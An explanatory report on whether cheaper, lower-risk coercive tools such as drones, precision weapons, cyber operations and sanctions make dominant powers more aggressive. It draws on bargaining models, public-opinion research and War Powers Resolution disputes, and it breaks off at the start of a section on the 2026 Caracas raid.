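# Does lowering the human cost of coercion make dominant powers more aggressive?

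## What do coercion, cost and aggression mean here?

In international politics, coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make another actor change its behaviour. A state may mass troops on a border, bomb a few military sites or freeze a government's bank accounts, and promise to stop once that government gives way. For most of history, military coercion put the state applying the pressure (the sender) at risk of losses, because its soldiers had to go near the people they were threatening. Several newer tools reduce this risk. Precision weapons, which steer themselves to a chosen point, let aircraft and ships strike from far away. Pilots fly armed drones from control stations, often on another continent. Cyber operations, which break into or disrupt computer systems, and economic sanctions, which restrict trade and finance, rarely put soldiers in danger.

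Dominant powers are states much stronger, globally or in their own region, than the ones they are dealing with. They are the best placed to use these tools. Scholars disagree about whether such states coerce others more when few of their own people die doing so. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects conflict to become more frequent and less decisive as machines replace soldiers. Other researchers have looked for such effects in experiments, conflict records and the history of particular campaigns. Their results are hard to compare, partly because they use "coercion", "cost" and "aggression" to mean different things.

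### Coercion and brute force

The modern vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* opens by distinguishing taking something from making someone hand it over. Brute force takes or destroys a thing without needing anyone's consent, while coercion leaves the decision with the target, the state or group under pressure. Gartzke illustrates the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands money under threat is coercing, even if he lands some blows, so long as the victim decides whether to comply. If he knocks the victim unconscious and goes through his pockets, he is taking the money by force (Gartzke's word is "conquest"). The two methods also suit different ends, since an army can seize land, people or goods, but only a government can change its own policy.

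Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's first chapter, that brute force has to overcome an enemy's strength, whereas a threat has to work on his wants and fears. Two states can hurt each other even if only one can overpower the other, so a country with no hope of winning a battle may still be able to make threats. A state has to use brute force for it to succeed, but the power to hurt works best in reserve, because a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade. He adds that a threat needs a credible assurance that the victim will be spared if he gives way, since otherwise he has no reason to.

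The same weapon can be used for brute force or coercion, depending on the sender's aim. Schelling's example was the American wars against the Comanches, where hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force and raiding their villages to make the survivors behave was coercion, though the dead might have looked much the same. Similarly, an air strike on a missile factory is brute force if the sender wants only to be rid of the missiles, and coercion if it wants the government to abandon the programme and means to strike again unless it does. Schelling listed "disarm and disable" among the things a country can do forcibly, so forcible disarmament, which means using attack or sabotage to remove a rival's ability to fight or retaliate, is brute force. Arms control by agreement is different because it requires the rival's consent.

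Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence keeps a target from starting something, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, makes it do something or stop something it is already doing. According to Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide for military officers, deterrence threatens punishment if the adversary acts, while in compellence the punishment usually continues until he acts. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compared deterring to laying a minefield and waiting. The compeller has to move first, set some kind of deadline and make clear how much is enough, because a demand to "go back" raises the question of how far. He also has to keep up the pressure until the other side yields, so he needs a form of pressure that he can tolerate for that long. His own costs therefore matter, and a tool that spares its users could in principle make a long campaign of pressure bearable.

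Schelling's example of bearable pressure is a supply cut-off. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than try, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more of them until it left the valley. This persuaded the French to withdraw.

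Both forms of coercion can rely on punishment, the prospect of pain, or on denial, the prospect that the target's military effort will fail. For example, a state can threaten punishment by aiming a missile at a capital, or denial by building a missile defence or a strong garrison.

Writers do not always keep to these distinctions. Some scholars say "coercion" when they mean compellence alone, and Biddle found an unpublished draft of American military doctrine that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. The same threat can also look like deterrence to the state making it and compellence to its target. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) gives the example of American warnings to China in the 1950s. Washington saw them as deterring an attack on Taiwan, but critics of that view pointed out that Beijing saw them as a demand to accept the division of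 its country. Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if the target would have to change something on the ground to comply. If a state seizes an islet, plants a flag and tells the previous owner to drop its claim, as Greece and Turkey did to each other in 1996, he does not count a compellent threat, because the previous owner can comply by doing nothing.

### Four kinds of cost

Gartzke lists financial, social and human consequences of war, and adds in a note that taboos, international law and the danger of other states uniting against an attacker also hold governments back. For the tools in question here the human part has to be split, because some of them spare one side and some the other. That gives four costs:

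- the sender's dead and injured
- the sender's money, including trade that it gives up
- the target's dead and injured, civilians as well as fighters
- political or retaliatory costs, which run from lost votes and court cases to angry allies and a counterblow from the target

An invasion usually raises all four at once. The newer tools lower some and leave others unchanged. The table compares each tool with the older alternative of sending troops, or crewed aircraft with unguided bombs, and shows what the tool is designed to do.

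| Tool | Sender's dead | Sender's money | Target's dead | Political or retaliatory costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons | Lowers: crews can fire from farther off | Unclear: dearer weapons, but fewer of them | Lowers for bystanders, not for the people aimed at | Lowers if fewer civilians die |
| Armed drones | Lowers: no crew on board | Often lowers, though some models are expensive | Not by itself | Lowers at home; the target can still hit back elsewhere |
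| Cyber operations | Lowers almost to nothing | Often lowers, though preparation takes skilled staff | Usually lowers | Lowers while the sender stays hidden |
| Sanctions | Lowers almost to nothing | Saves military spending, loses trade | No blast deaths, but shortages can kill | Lowers the risk of an armed reply; may strain relations with allies |

Drones are the simplest case. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted in Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, wrote that drones lower the cost of force by removing the risk that pilots will be killed. Removing that risk does not protect people on the ground. Precision protects them up to a point, and Gartzke writes that it makes war less costly "to all but the intended target". Sanctions look bloodless at the start. Schelling observed that a blockade hurts nobody on its first day, but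 Gartzke notes that the British blockade in the First World War eventually starved Germany into submission. Sanctions can therefore have a large human cost for the target and almost none for the sender, so the phrase "low human cost" is unclear unless the writer specifies which side it refers to.

Deaths on the target's side are a cost to the sender because they bring condemnation and legal trouble, but the target's fear of loss also gives a coercive threat its force. Schelling remarked that threatening to collide with an unmanned vehicle is useless, since there is nobody inside to frighten. A tool that harms hardly anyone may therefore bring its sender little blame but also little leverage.

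Force that costs less per use can still cost more in total. A state that strikes ten times as often at a fifth of the cost per strike spends twice as much. Likewise, if each strike kills a fifth as many people on the receiving end, ten times as many strikes kill twice as many people.

### Four meanings of "more aggressive"

In law, aggression means an unlawful attack. This report uses the word more broadly, without implying that the force was justified or unjustified. A dominant power could become more aggressive in at least four ways, which researchers can measure separately.

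A dominant power could become more aggressive in four ways. It could use force more often, which researchers can measure by counting strikes, raids or armed disputes per year. It could use force at a lower level of provocation, such as by firing missiles after an incident that it would once have answered with a protest. Measuring this requires recording what happened just before each use of force. It could also make larger demands. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes a coercer that wants the biggest concession it can get but also wants to avoid the costs of war, which becomes more likely as it asks for more. Finally, its conflicts could escalate further, either in intensity, with more deaths and heavier weapons, or in geographical scope, with fighting in more countries.

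The four measures of aggression can move in opposite directions. A government that replaces invasions with regular drone strikes uses force more often but escalates less. One whose threats are believed may make larger demands without using force. A strike meant only to kill a militant commander adds to the frequency count but involves no demand, so it is not evidence about the size of demands. Gartzke writes that technological powers can start conflicts, or widen their scope or intensity, with little internal debate. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

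Demands and escalation are harder to measure than how often states use force. Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and backed the demand with a military threat. He sorted the demands by subject: territory appears in 123 episodes, policy in 99, the removal or replacement of leaders in 23 and reparations in 15, with some episodes under several headings. Subject is a poor guide to the size of a demand, because an uninhabited rock and a province both count as territory. For intensity, he records only whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths, because finer figures do not exist for most crises. A threat followed by a few precise strikes that killed a dozen people would therefore be recorded the same way as one that killed nobody.

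### Why the question is hard to test

Comparing states that own armed drones with states that don't does not by itself isolate the effect of drones, because governments choose to acquire them, and the first to do so tend to be strong, rich and already fighting. The first three users were the United States in 2001, Israel in 2004 and Britain in 2008. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, set out to separate two explanations of who gets drones, the threats a state faces and its capacity to build or buy them. *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) found that security threats such as terrorism and the type of regime both played a part in the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Drone owners are therefore likely to have more enemies than the states they are compared with. Major powers were also threatening other states before armed drones came into use. They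 were the threatening state in 134 of the 242 pairings of threatener and target in Sechser's collection, which ends in 2001, the year armed drones were first used.

Before-and-after comparisons of a single country have a related problem. The United States began using armed drones in the same year as the attacks of 11 September, which would have sent American forces abroad even without drones.

The number of drone strikes is an imperfect measure of aggression. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), the United States had carried out thousands of drone strikes by late 2020, from attacks on al Qaeda to the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. A total gives the killing of Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior officers, the same weight as a strike on a pickup truck. It also doesn't separate strikes that replaced raids by commandos or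 crewed aircraft from strikes that would not have happened without drones, and only the latter show a state using force more often. The total is also incomplete. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that three American administrations acknowledged the broad pattern of their strikes but kept those outside recognised battlefields under "a veil of secrecy".

Researchers who count conflicts instead of strikes mostly use two datasets. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data record threats, displays and uses of force short of war by one state against another. The International Crisis Behavior data record moments when a state saw a threat to its basic values, a limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting. Neither was built to study coercion. Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come from Democracies* (2012) quotes the political scientists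 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser complaining that most cases are events such as skirmishes, airspace violations and fishing-boat incidents in which nobody demanded anything, and that the data do not separate victories by brute force from victories by threat. In his own count, Sechser could match only 124 of 1,881 militarized disputes between 1918 and 2001 to a compellent threat, and 117 of 435 crises.

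His collection fixes this problem by including only threats that make an explicit demand, and by recording separately whether the target complied or the sender imposed its will by force. Iraq in 1990 counts as a failed threat followed by compulsion, because Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait and a coalition drove his forces out. But these rules exclude threats of sanctions alone and threats against rebels and terrorist groups, who have been the main targets of American drones. No comparably careful collection covers both threats and uses of force for the newest tools.

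Better record-keeping cannot capture crises that never happen. Schelling pointed to Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the Danes had submitted to the threat of violence, leaving little violence to record. Sechser likewise argues that the two standard collections can miss both threats that work at once and threats the target ignores.

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, shows how much studying only recorded crises can distort a result. A state decides whether to start a crisis partly by judging how likely its opponent is to resist. If resistance looks likely, only a state that badly wants to change things will go ahead, and such a state is hard to stop. The defender's threat therefore tends to fail in the recorded crises where it was most believable, although believable threats may have prevented many other crises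 from starting. If a dominant power acquires a cheap and accurate weapon, neighbours who fear it may give way before anyone makes a demand, and the recorded quarrels would be those with the most stubborn opponents. The power would then have fewer recorded crises and less success in them, even though its hold over its neighbours had grown.

Scholars can read even a full historical record in opposite ways. Fearon describes two teams that agreed on what deterrence meant and studied many of the same crises. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases as real attempts at deterrence and counted at most two successes. The teams differed mainly in how much evidence they required that a government had seriously meant to attack or defend.

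The selection problem is smaller in some cases. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, observe that selection in nuclear threats depends on what both sides know beforehand. A weapon that one side reveals only during a crisis cannot have influenced the decision to enter it, so its effect on the outcome is easier to see. The same might be true of the first use of a secret cyber tool or a new drone, but only until other governments learn to expect such weapons.

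## Why might cheaper force lead to more force?

People usually buy more of something when its price falls, and governments might likewise use force more often when they expect to lose fewer of their own people. But a weaker state that knows its rival can now fight with fewer losses may concede more than before, which would avoid a war. Whether lower losses lead to more force depends on why states ever fight when they could settle.

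### A deal that both sides prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon pointed out that war is wasteful for both sides. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever terms they reach after fighting, and saved the lives and money. He then asked what stops them from doing so.

In his model, two states, A and B, both want something of value, such as a stretch of land. A's share of it is x, a number between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Fighting costs A a and B b, both as fractions of the value of the prize. A can therefore expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any x above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any x below p + b, so both prefer any x between those two values to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war, a + b.

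Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. This assumes that the prize can be divided or that one side can compensate the other, and that neither side enjoys a gamble for its own sake.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that war costs each state 0.2, which gives a range from 0.3 to 0.7. If A buys weapons that cut its own cost to 0.04, the range becomes 0.46 to 0.7, and A rejects settlements that it used to accept. A's gain depends on how the two bargain. If they settle at the middle of the range, A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If A can make a demand that B must accept or fight over, as in Fearon's version, it asks for p + b, the most that B will concede. That is 0.70 whatever war costs A, so the new weapons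 don't increase its share. Either way, as long as both sides know all the numbers, B gives way and nobody fights, so lowering A's cost of war can lead to larger demands without more wars.

Cheaper force can also bring more disputes. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, use the standard rule that a state is willing to fight when its chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds its costs. A state with an even chance of winning a war that costs it 20 will fight only for prizes worth more than 40. If the war costs it 4, it will fight for anything worth more than 8.

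### When the sender does not know what the target will bear

War can occur in the model when A does not know b, B's cost of fighting. That cost depends on the damage B's leaders expect and on how much they care about the prize, which outsiders can only guess. Suppose A knows that b lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, x, and B fights if b is less than x − p. The chance of war is therefore (x − p)/C.

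A larger demand gives A more if B yields but makes war more likely. Write d for x − p, the amount that A asks for beyond its chance of winning. A's expected payoff is (1 − d/C)(p + d) + (d/C)(p − a), which simplifies to p + d − d(d + a)/C. It is greatest when d = (C − a)/2. A's best demand is then

x = p + (C − a)/2

and the chance of war is

1/2 − a/(2C).

If a is at least C, A asks only for p and B always accepts. The table shows four cases with p = 0.5. Its last two columns give the chance of war times the average cost of a war to each side.

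| A's cost (a) | B's highest possible cost (C) | A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected loss from fighting | B's expected loss from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 25% | 5.0% of the prize | 1.3% of the prize |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 45% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 50% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 30% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

When A's losses from fighting fall from 0.20 to 0.04, A demands more and the chance of war almost doubles. The two sides' combined losses from fighting stay about the same, but B now bears most of them. Even with no losses from fighting, A does not always fight. It limits its demand because it would rather have 0.70 peacefully than the 0.50 it can expect from a war.

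In the last row, war has become cheap for B as well. The chance of war is 30%, only a little higher than in the first row, because it depends on the ratio of a to C and would not change if both costs fell in the same proportion. B now has little to lose by fighting and will resist smaller demands, so A asks for less. In this example, the risk of war rises when force becomes cheap for one side only, as it does when a dominant power acquires a weapon that its target lacks.

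Fearon proved the main result for a wide range of assumptions about B's cost. Once A's own cost is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. But his proof assumes that B's cost might be close to zero. If A knew that b lay between 0.2 and 0.4, it would demand 0.70, B would always accept, and a fall in A's cost to zero would make no difference. This exception may not cover weak states, even though they usually have much to lose in a war with a strong one, because the model measures costs relative to the value of what is in dispute. A government fighting for its survival, or insurgents fighting for their homeland, may have a very low b even though they expect to suffer terribly.

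B could try to tell A how much it would endure, but A has little reason to believe it, because every target gains by sounding ready to fight. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, according to Fearon, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

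The cost a covers the whole war, including whatever B does in return. Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons greatly reduce the cost of using force, but not the cost of war against an opponent who can still do heavy damage to the sender's society. Against such an opponent, a hardly falls. It falls most when the target is weak, and they add that even cheap threats can be believable in that case.

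RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, reaches a similar but more hedged conclusion using a more elaborate game, in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In that game, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by lowering its economic cost, improving the chances of success or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The result about the chances of success depends on how the game is set up. In the worked example above, raising p alone increases A's demand but does not change the chance of war.

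### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Two states can also fight when neither is uncertain about anything. A dominant power may expect a rival to grow stronger and then demand more. The rival could promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can enforce the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

In his model the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and stays there. States value each period's benefits at a fraction δ of the previous period's, and war costs the declining state c. Even if the rising state hands over the entire prize in the first period, the declining state does better by attacking when

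δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A lower c makes this easier to satisfy. Suppose each period is a year, δ = 0.9, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 30% to 35%. The left side is then 0.015. The declining state does not attack if war costs it twice the yearly value of the prize, which makes the right side 0.02, but it does attack if war costs it one year's value, which makes the right side 0.01. The cost matters less to a more patient state, because it is incurred once while the benefits continue for years. At δ = 0.99 the right side is a hundredth as large.

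Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good. For very patient states, attacking now is better if the rival's gain in its chance of winning, written Δ, satisfies

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect its current chance of winning times the share of the prize that survives the war. If it waits, it keeps what is left after conceding enough to its stronger rival to avoid war. Suppose the rival's chance of winning rises from 30% to 50%. If war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and waiting is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so there is peace. If war destroys only 4%, fighting is worth 0.67 and waiting 0.52, so the declining state attacks. In general, a rival's chance of winning can rise by up to 25 percentage points without provoking a war that would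 destroy a fifth of the prize, but only by about 4 points if the war would destroy 4%. A weapon that spares the attacker's soldiers but ruins the territory would lower d less than one that spares both.

The advantage of striking first works in a similar way. Fearon shows that no settlement can hold if the gap between a state's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when it is attacked exceeds the two sides' combined costs. With chances of 60% and 45%, the gap is 0.15. If war costs each side 0.2, peace holds, and it still holds if only one side's cost drops to 0.04. If both drop to 0.04, the combined cost is 0.08 and each side has a reason to shoot first. He doubts that leaders often face such an extreme situation, since the powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving less room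 for a deal.

A rising state could prevent this by holding itself back. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why it does not reduce its expected future power, much as states create demilitarised zones to limit their ability to attack. Powell's condition suggests that when a rival can attack at little cost, the rising state has more reason to offer such limits but must accept much tighter ones, which makes an agreement harder to reach. In the example above, its growth would be limited to 4 points instead of 25.

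### Cheap wars that settle little

Gartzke expects machines to make conflict more frequent but less decisive, largely because of what happens once fighting starts. In the same bargaining theory, a war ends when both sides come to agree on what more fighting would bring, which they learn by fighting. A battle fought by machines shows whose machines are better, but it reveals little about resolve, because the state that sent them has put little at risk. He compares it to stepping on an ant in the garden, which is poor evidence of how much he loves gardening but explains why ants live underground.

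The weaker side therefore has reason to hope that its opponent does not care very much. It avoids decisive battles, which it would lose, and tries to outlast the stronger side, which loses little by continuing. This is why Gartzke expects one-sided machine wars to last longer than the wars they replace. Two-sided machine wars have a related problem, because a state that has lost only robots will give up only minor things and can build more robots. This matches the last row of the table, in which a target that loses little by fighting concedes little.

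Gartzke also expects the weaker side to look for other ways to inflict harm. Destroying a drone achieves little if its owner can replace it, and there may be no enemy soldiers within reach. That leaves the technological power's leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians as targets, so he predicts more bombings and terrorism. His main example of casualties leading a strong state to back down is Somalia, where President Clinton withdrew after the warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 American soldiers. The case shows that a modest number of deaths can end a marginal commitment, but it doesn't show that fighters turn to civilians when they have no soldiers to attack. Gartzke acknowledges that no war has been fought without human combatants, so this part of his argument is a prediction. He also lists giving in and avoiding the fight as possible responses, and many armed groups could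 not reach a distant power's cities.

If he is right, a may not stay low. A sender that foresees retaliation will count it as part of the cost of war and demand less. A sender that overlooks it might demand 0.68, as if war cost it 0.04, and run a 45% risk of a war that actually costs it 0.2.

Gartzke is less definite about how often conflicts will occur than his abstract suggests. Later in the article he writes that automation should mainly move conflicts from one place to another. Some opponents will see that resistance is hopeless and settle, while strong states will use force in places they once considered too marginal. This fits the rule about which prizes are worth fighting for, since a cheaper war makes smaller ones worthwhile. The total number of conflicts could therefore stay steady while the places where a dominant power is willing to fight change.

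### What the neighbours conclude

A dominant power usually has more than one weaker neighbour, and each watches what it does to the others. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker with two possible victims. Everyone knows which victim the attacker values more, but only the attacker knows how much it would gain from each. It attacks the one it values more first. If this victim fights, the bystander decides whether to help. Surrendering is better than fighting alone but worse than fighting together, so a bystander who knew that it would be attacked next would always help.

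The cost of an attack affects what a bystander can infer from it. This cost includes diplomatic, moral and reputational damage as well as money and lives. If attacks cost almost nothing, nearly any victim is worth attacking, so an attacker who has struck one neighbour will probably strike the bystander too. If attacks are costly, the attacker may have had a special reason for attacking this victim. A costly attack can therefore look exceptional, so the bystander stays out and the first victim surrenders.

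Che and colleagues consider a case in which the attacker's gain from each victim is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the victims fight together, the attacker has a 20% chance of winning. By fighting, each victim loses 40% of what it would lose if conquered. The bystander helps if it thinks its chance of being attacked next is above 60%. That chance is (1 − k)/(1 + k), where k is the cost of an attack, so the bystander helps when k is below 0.25.

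When k is below 0.25, the victims stand together. The attacker goes ahead only if a 20% chance of winning both is worth more than the cost of two attacks, which is true 87.5% of the time when k is 0.05, half the time when k is 0.10 and never when k is 0.20. At 0.25 the bystander stops helping, and the probability of an attack jumps from zero to 93.75%. It then falls to 75% when k is 0.5. If a dominant power's cost fell from 0.30 to 0.22, the probability of an attack would drop from 91% to zero, because its neighbours would unite against it. If the cost then fell to 0.05, attacks would become common again, since even a united defence would be too weak to deter them. In this model, very low costs make attacks common, but attacks don't steadily increase as the cost falls.

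The figures above assume the outcome that suits the attacker best, but at costs above 0.25 the model also allows one in which the victims stand together and nobody attacks. If the victims' response is uncertain, attacks still jump at 0.25, but above that cost they are less frequent than in these figures. The model also fits campaigns of conquest better than drone strikes on militants, because such strikes seldom give a neighbouring government a victim to defend.

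Treaties can change the outcome even when the cost of force stays the same. A collective-defence treaty penalises a bystander that stays out, so it can keep potential victims united even when a costly attack looks like an exception. A non-aggression pact between the attacker and the bystander reassures the bystander and leaves the first victim exposed. As a loose parallel, Che and colleagues cite the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made it easier to see the invasion of Poland as a limited war, although Germany went on to attack the Soviet Union in 1941.

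## Do citizens and laws restrain wars that risk no soldiers?

The bargaining models treat each state as a single actor that bears the whole cost of its wars. In practice, the leaders who choose a war rarely do the fighting, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant based a theory of peace on that fact. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that citizens will be slow to begin a war if the government needs their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the country as his property, Kant wrote, does not have to give up even his banquets and hunts, so he can start a war for trivial reasons.

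Danger to soldiers is only one of Kant's four burdens, and he knew that governments could hide others. He wanted to stop states from borrowing for foreign quarrels, because credit made it easy for rulers to start wars.

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps made a similar case in *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012). Moral hazard means taking more risks because someone else bears the consequences, as when a driver with generous insurance parks carelessly. They compared a state with armed drones to Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible and, once nobody can punish him, seduces the queen and kills the king. They argued that a government that can strike without losing anyone likewise has less reason to ask whether it should.

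The term "moral hazard" fits drones only in part. When a drone crashes, no pilot dies and nobody else dies in the pilot's place, so the drone removes that risk instead of shifting it to others. Moral hazard comes from the harm that remains, which falls on bystanders near the target or on people the other side attacks in revenge. The argument also assumes both that citizens object less to a war when few of their soldiers die and that governments hold back when citizens object.

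### Casualties and public support

The American political scientist John Mueller studied how casualties affect public support for war in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He compared polls taken during the Korean and Vietnam wars with the number of Americans killed or wounded by the date of each poll. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold, so it fell as much when they rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000. If that is right, early casualties do the most political damage, and a weapon that prevents them protects a government when its support is most vulnerable.

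But total casualties can only rise, so any decline in support over time will seem to follow them, whatever its cause. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that the public tolerates casualties better than Mueller's curve suggests. They surveyed Americans about the Iraq war between October 2003 and November 2004, asking whether the war was right, whether it would succeed and how many military deaths they would accept. People who expected success tolerated the most deaths, and this expectation mattered more than their view of whether the war was right. Polls on President Bush also supported the argument. American deaths lowered his approval during the occupation, but not during the invasion or after the United States handed formal power to an Iraqi government in June 2004.

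The political scientists Adam Berinsky and James Druckman objected that people who already support a war may say it will succeed in order to justify their view, which would make expected success a result of support and not its cause. Mueller pointed out in *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005) that over half of Americans called the Iraq war a mistake by early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died in combat. Opposition to the Vietnam War reached that level only after nearly 20,000 deaths. This supports his claim that casualties erode support, but also shows that the same number of deaths can reduce support by very different amounts in different wars.

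By Mueller's curve, public support for a long drone campaign should hold as long as Americans stay safe. If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, though, support could fade even without American deaths, once people conclude that the strikes achieve nothing.

### Who would have to fight

Conscription experiments test Kant's idea more directly because they change how likely citizens are to bear the burdens of war themselves. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) asked Americans whether a war was worth fighting and varied whether the army consisted of volunteers or conscripts. They found lower support with conscripts and traced the difference to self-interest.

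Later experiments complicate this. *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* tested support for defending South Korea. The prospect of a draft lowered support among Democrats, though by less if it would spread the sacrifice more equally, while Republicans' support did not change. In an experiment summarised by Peace Science Digest, the draft lowered support in both parties, and only Democrats' support recovered when they learned that it would make sacrifice more equal. Some people therefore seem to care about who bears the burden as well as how large it is. These experiments vary only who would be sent to fight, whereas drone experiments can test support for wars in which nobody is sent.

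Several studies find that conscription reduces public support for war, but according to Margulies's *Drafting restraint*, there is little evidence that states with conscription start fewer conflicts. He points out that the statistical tests treat all conscription alike, as if any draft made war burdensome enough to hold a government back. Calling up a small fraction of young men for a few months may not put much pressure on voters. There is also a selection problem, since states with dangerous neighbours are more likely both to conscript and to end up in conflicts.

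Kant also assumed that the government would ask its citizens before going to war. Citizens cannot stop an operation they learn about the next morning, so their influence depends partly on laws that require leaders to seek their consent.

### The 60-day limit

In the United States, the main law of this kind is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, after years of frustration at its minor role in the Vietnam War. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can claim another 30 days in an emergency (Jacobson 2026, *The war powers resolution on the Iran war*).

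The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes the House committee's report on the choice of the word. The committee thought it broader than "armed conflict" and meant it to cover even a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower reading, under which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. By that definition, a drone campaign against people who cannot shoot back might never count as hostilities.

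In 2011, the United States took part in NATO's air campaign in Libya for more than 60 days without congressional authorisation. Government lawyers disagreed about whether the operations had to stop. The Obama administration decided that they were not hostilities because the mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO; few Americans were in danger; escalation was unlikely; and the strikes were limited, with some carried out by Predator drones. The second and third reasons relied on the absence of American ground troops. Many in Congress disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a bipartisan text declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities, but the campaign continued.

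The Trump administration went further in November 2025. On 2 September it had begun killing people it accused of smuggling drugs by boat in the Caribbean and later the Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which set the law's deadline at 3 November. By 2 November it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice binds the executive branch, then reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told the *Washington Post* that the law concerned putting American personnel "in harm's way". The official said that most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on board.

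Under this argument, the safer a weapon keeps American forces, the longer a president can use it without asking Congress. The low risk to Americans was one of several considerations in 2011, along with the support of a UN resolution, but it was the main reason officials gave in 2025.

The strongest evidence against the argument is that earlier presidents reported such strikes as hostilities. The Clinton administration did so for its 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, although the missiles put hardly any Americans at risk. The Obama administration did the same for its 2016 strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen, and the first Trump administration for its strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Just Security also points out that the government contradicted itself by claiming to be in an armed conflict with drug traffickers, to justify killing them, while denying that it was engaged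 in hostilities, a term that Congress had meant to be broader than "armed conflict".

It is harder to say how much difference it made to claim that drones keep Americans safe. The boat strikes went on, and CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) reports 231 dead in 69 strikes by 20 September 2026. But presidents have also passed the 60-day deadline when Americans were in danger. In 1999 Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorised this by funding it. In the 2026 war with Iran, in which Iranian fire killed American troops, the Trump administration maintained that a ceasefire in April had "terminated" the hostilities before the 60 days ran out on 1 May. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejects that argument too. The claim about drones is therefore one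 of several ways around a deadline that presidents had already avoided without it.

The word "hostilities" still matters because Congress's fast-track procedure for ordering troops home also depends on it. If a drone campaign does not count as hostilities, a president can argue that a resolution to end it has no legal basis.

### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife at a fortified military base in Caracas and took them to New York to face drug charges. According to Fortune (2026), more than 150 aircraft took part, and the troops were leaving over the sea within two and a half hours of reaching the compound.

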